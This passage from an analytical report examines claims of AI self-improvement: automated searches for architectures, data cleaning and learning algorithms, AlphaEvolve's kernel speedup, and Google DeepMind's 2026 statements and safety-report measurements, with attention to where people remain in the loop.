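| Learning algorithm, OlympiadBench score | GRPO: 45.92% | 50.96% | 14 billion parameters |

The architecture search looked for alternatives that need less computation than standard attention, whose computation grows with the square of the text's length. It ran for 1,773 rounds, starting with models of about 20 million parameters. In a second stage with 340 million parameters, 105 designs beat the human-designed DeltaNet, and Xu and colleagues trained five of them at full size. The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2, a recent human design, beat it by 0.34.

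Most of this gain is on the benchmarks that guided the search. The best design beat DeltaNet by an average of 1.52 points on those benchmarks, but by only 0.25 on six others. Across all five designs, the average gain was 0.77 points on the search benchmarks and 0.29 on the others. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from selecting designs that suited the search benchmarks, as in the searches for coding agents. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot write optimized kernels for its designs, so these may run more slowly than human designs.

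In the data experiment, the system wrote instructions for cleaning 672 billion tokens of academic text, and 504 billion remained after cleaning. During the search, a language model rated pairs of original and cleaned documents. Only the final comparison involved training models from scratch. The model trained on the cleaned text scored 3.96 points higher than one trained on the original text and 1.71 points higher than one trained on DCLM, the best human-made dataset tested.

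Four multiple-choice benchmarks account for almost nine tenths of the 3.96-point average gain. The model trained on the original text scored close to random guessing on all four. On MMLU, which has four options per question, cleaning the text raised the score from 27.5% to 46.1%. The average gain on the other 14 benchmarks was only 0.6 points. The gain on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without offering options, was 1.3 points. Cleaning may have helped the model learn to answer multiple-choice questions more than it added to the model's knowledge. That would still be a useful improvement, but a narrower one than the average suggests.

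The search for learning algorithms started from GRPO, as POISE's did. One of the new algorithms judges each answer by comparing it with every other answer in its group instead of with the group's average. The headline gain is 12.5 points on the AMC competition problems, but the scores are consistent with a set of only 40 problems, which would make the gain five more correct answers. The best algorithm's gains of 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 5.0 on OlympiadBench are better evidence of an improvement because those benchmarks are larger. The weakest of the five algorithms in the final table barely differed from GRPO on most benchmarks.

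The system relied heavily on human research. For the architecture search, Xu and colleagues supplied about 150 notes from 100 papers. They trace 51.7% of all designs to these notes, 38.2% to the system's own experience, and 10.1% to new ideas. Among the 105 successful designs, they trace 44.8% to experience and 6.6% to new ideas.

Xu and colleagues tested each of the three results on a different model, and did not use any of these models to run the next search. The results show that program search can find improvements in several parts of training, at the scale of research models, but they do not demonstrate the "coherent, end-to-end closed loop for AI self-improvement" that Xu and colleagues describe.

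### Where the loop depends on people

Pushmeet Kohli (2026) of Google describes AlphaEvolve's technology as "self-improving algorithms". This description doesn't literally fit the Gemini kernel, because the rule that Google installed is fixed code and AlphaEvolve's own search code also stayed the same. If anything improves itself here, it is the larger system of Google's models, its engineers and the software they share. That system forms a loop only if a better kernel makes training cheaper, cheaper training produces a better model, and the better model searches more effectively.

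| Link | Measured | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Search to better kernel | Yes: 23% faster | Chose the problem, built the evaluator and collected the matrix shapes |
| Better kernel to cheaper training | Yes: 1% less time | Put the new rule into use |
| Cheaper training to better model | No | Decided how to use the saved computing |
| Better model to better search | Only in general | Connected newer models to AlphaEvolve |

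The third link is probably weak. Suppose a model's error falls by 5% whenever its developers double the computing used for training. An extra 1% of computing would then lower the error by about 0.07%, far too little to notice in a search. Google may instead have used the saving to finish sooner or spend less, in which case the model would not have improved.

The evidence for the fourth link is that AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication with a single small model than with its usual mix of models. A better model seems to help, but we can infer little about the effect of a 1% saving from the gap between a small model and a large one.

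Novikov and colleagues call the gains from self-improvement so far "moderate". For future work, they propose training the next model on what AlphaEvolve discovers. This would be more direct because it wouldn't rely on more efficient training to produce a better model.

It is unclear whether the 2025 kernel still matters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that Google trained Argon, a Gemini model from autumn 2026, on TPUs with JAX, the software for which AlphaEvolve tuned the kernel. The new rule could therefore have helped train Argon, but Google has not said so. A new generation of chips or a different model architecture might have made the rule obsolete.

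### Google DeepMind's claims in 2026

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, made a much broader claim in a Financial Times interview that November. He credited recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to develop their successors, with the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, and said that Google would keep human oversight of the process (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026) notes that the interview disclosed neither the size of the self-improvement nor the full training process.

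GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) reports, based on Kavukcuoglu's remarks, that agents test hypotheses, build and train trial models, and analyse the results in parts of the research process. They directly control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and Google plans to increase their share. The models also generate some of their own training data and explore solutions that human data does not contain. This resembles the direct route that Novikov and colleagues proposed, but producing the next Gemini is not automatic and still requires people.

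The best available measurements come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), iXBT's Russian account of that report, Google DeepMind concluded from a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists that AI research had not accelerated significantly from start to finish. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but staff handed only 11.9% of code changes over completely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still chose research directions, designed experiments and diagnosed training problems.

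The safety report also tracked Gemini's progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points per month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 per month afterwards, about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to AI speeding up the research.

Kavukcuoglu's claim and the safety report may both be right, because Amdahl's law applies to research too. If writing code takes a fifth of a project's time and agents make it five times as fast, researchers would notice a dramatic change in their coding, but the whole project would still take 84% of its former time. The agents' contribution may also have grown since the report, and Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, but it has published no later measurements that would show such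 growth.

Frequent releases are weak evidence of self-improvement. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* (2026) reports that in September, Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick pointed to new Gemini versions only weeks apart as a sign that the process was speeding up. But Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying, in an earlier interview about Gemini 3.6 and 3.7, that many of the ideas in those versions went back "a year or more" and that several parallel lines of research had produced results at once. To separate the two explanations, Google would have to compare similar research projects with and without the agents, and measure how good the resulting models are as well as how quickly they appear.
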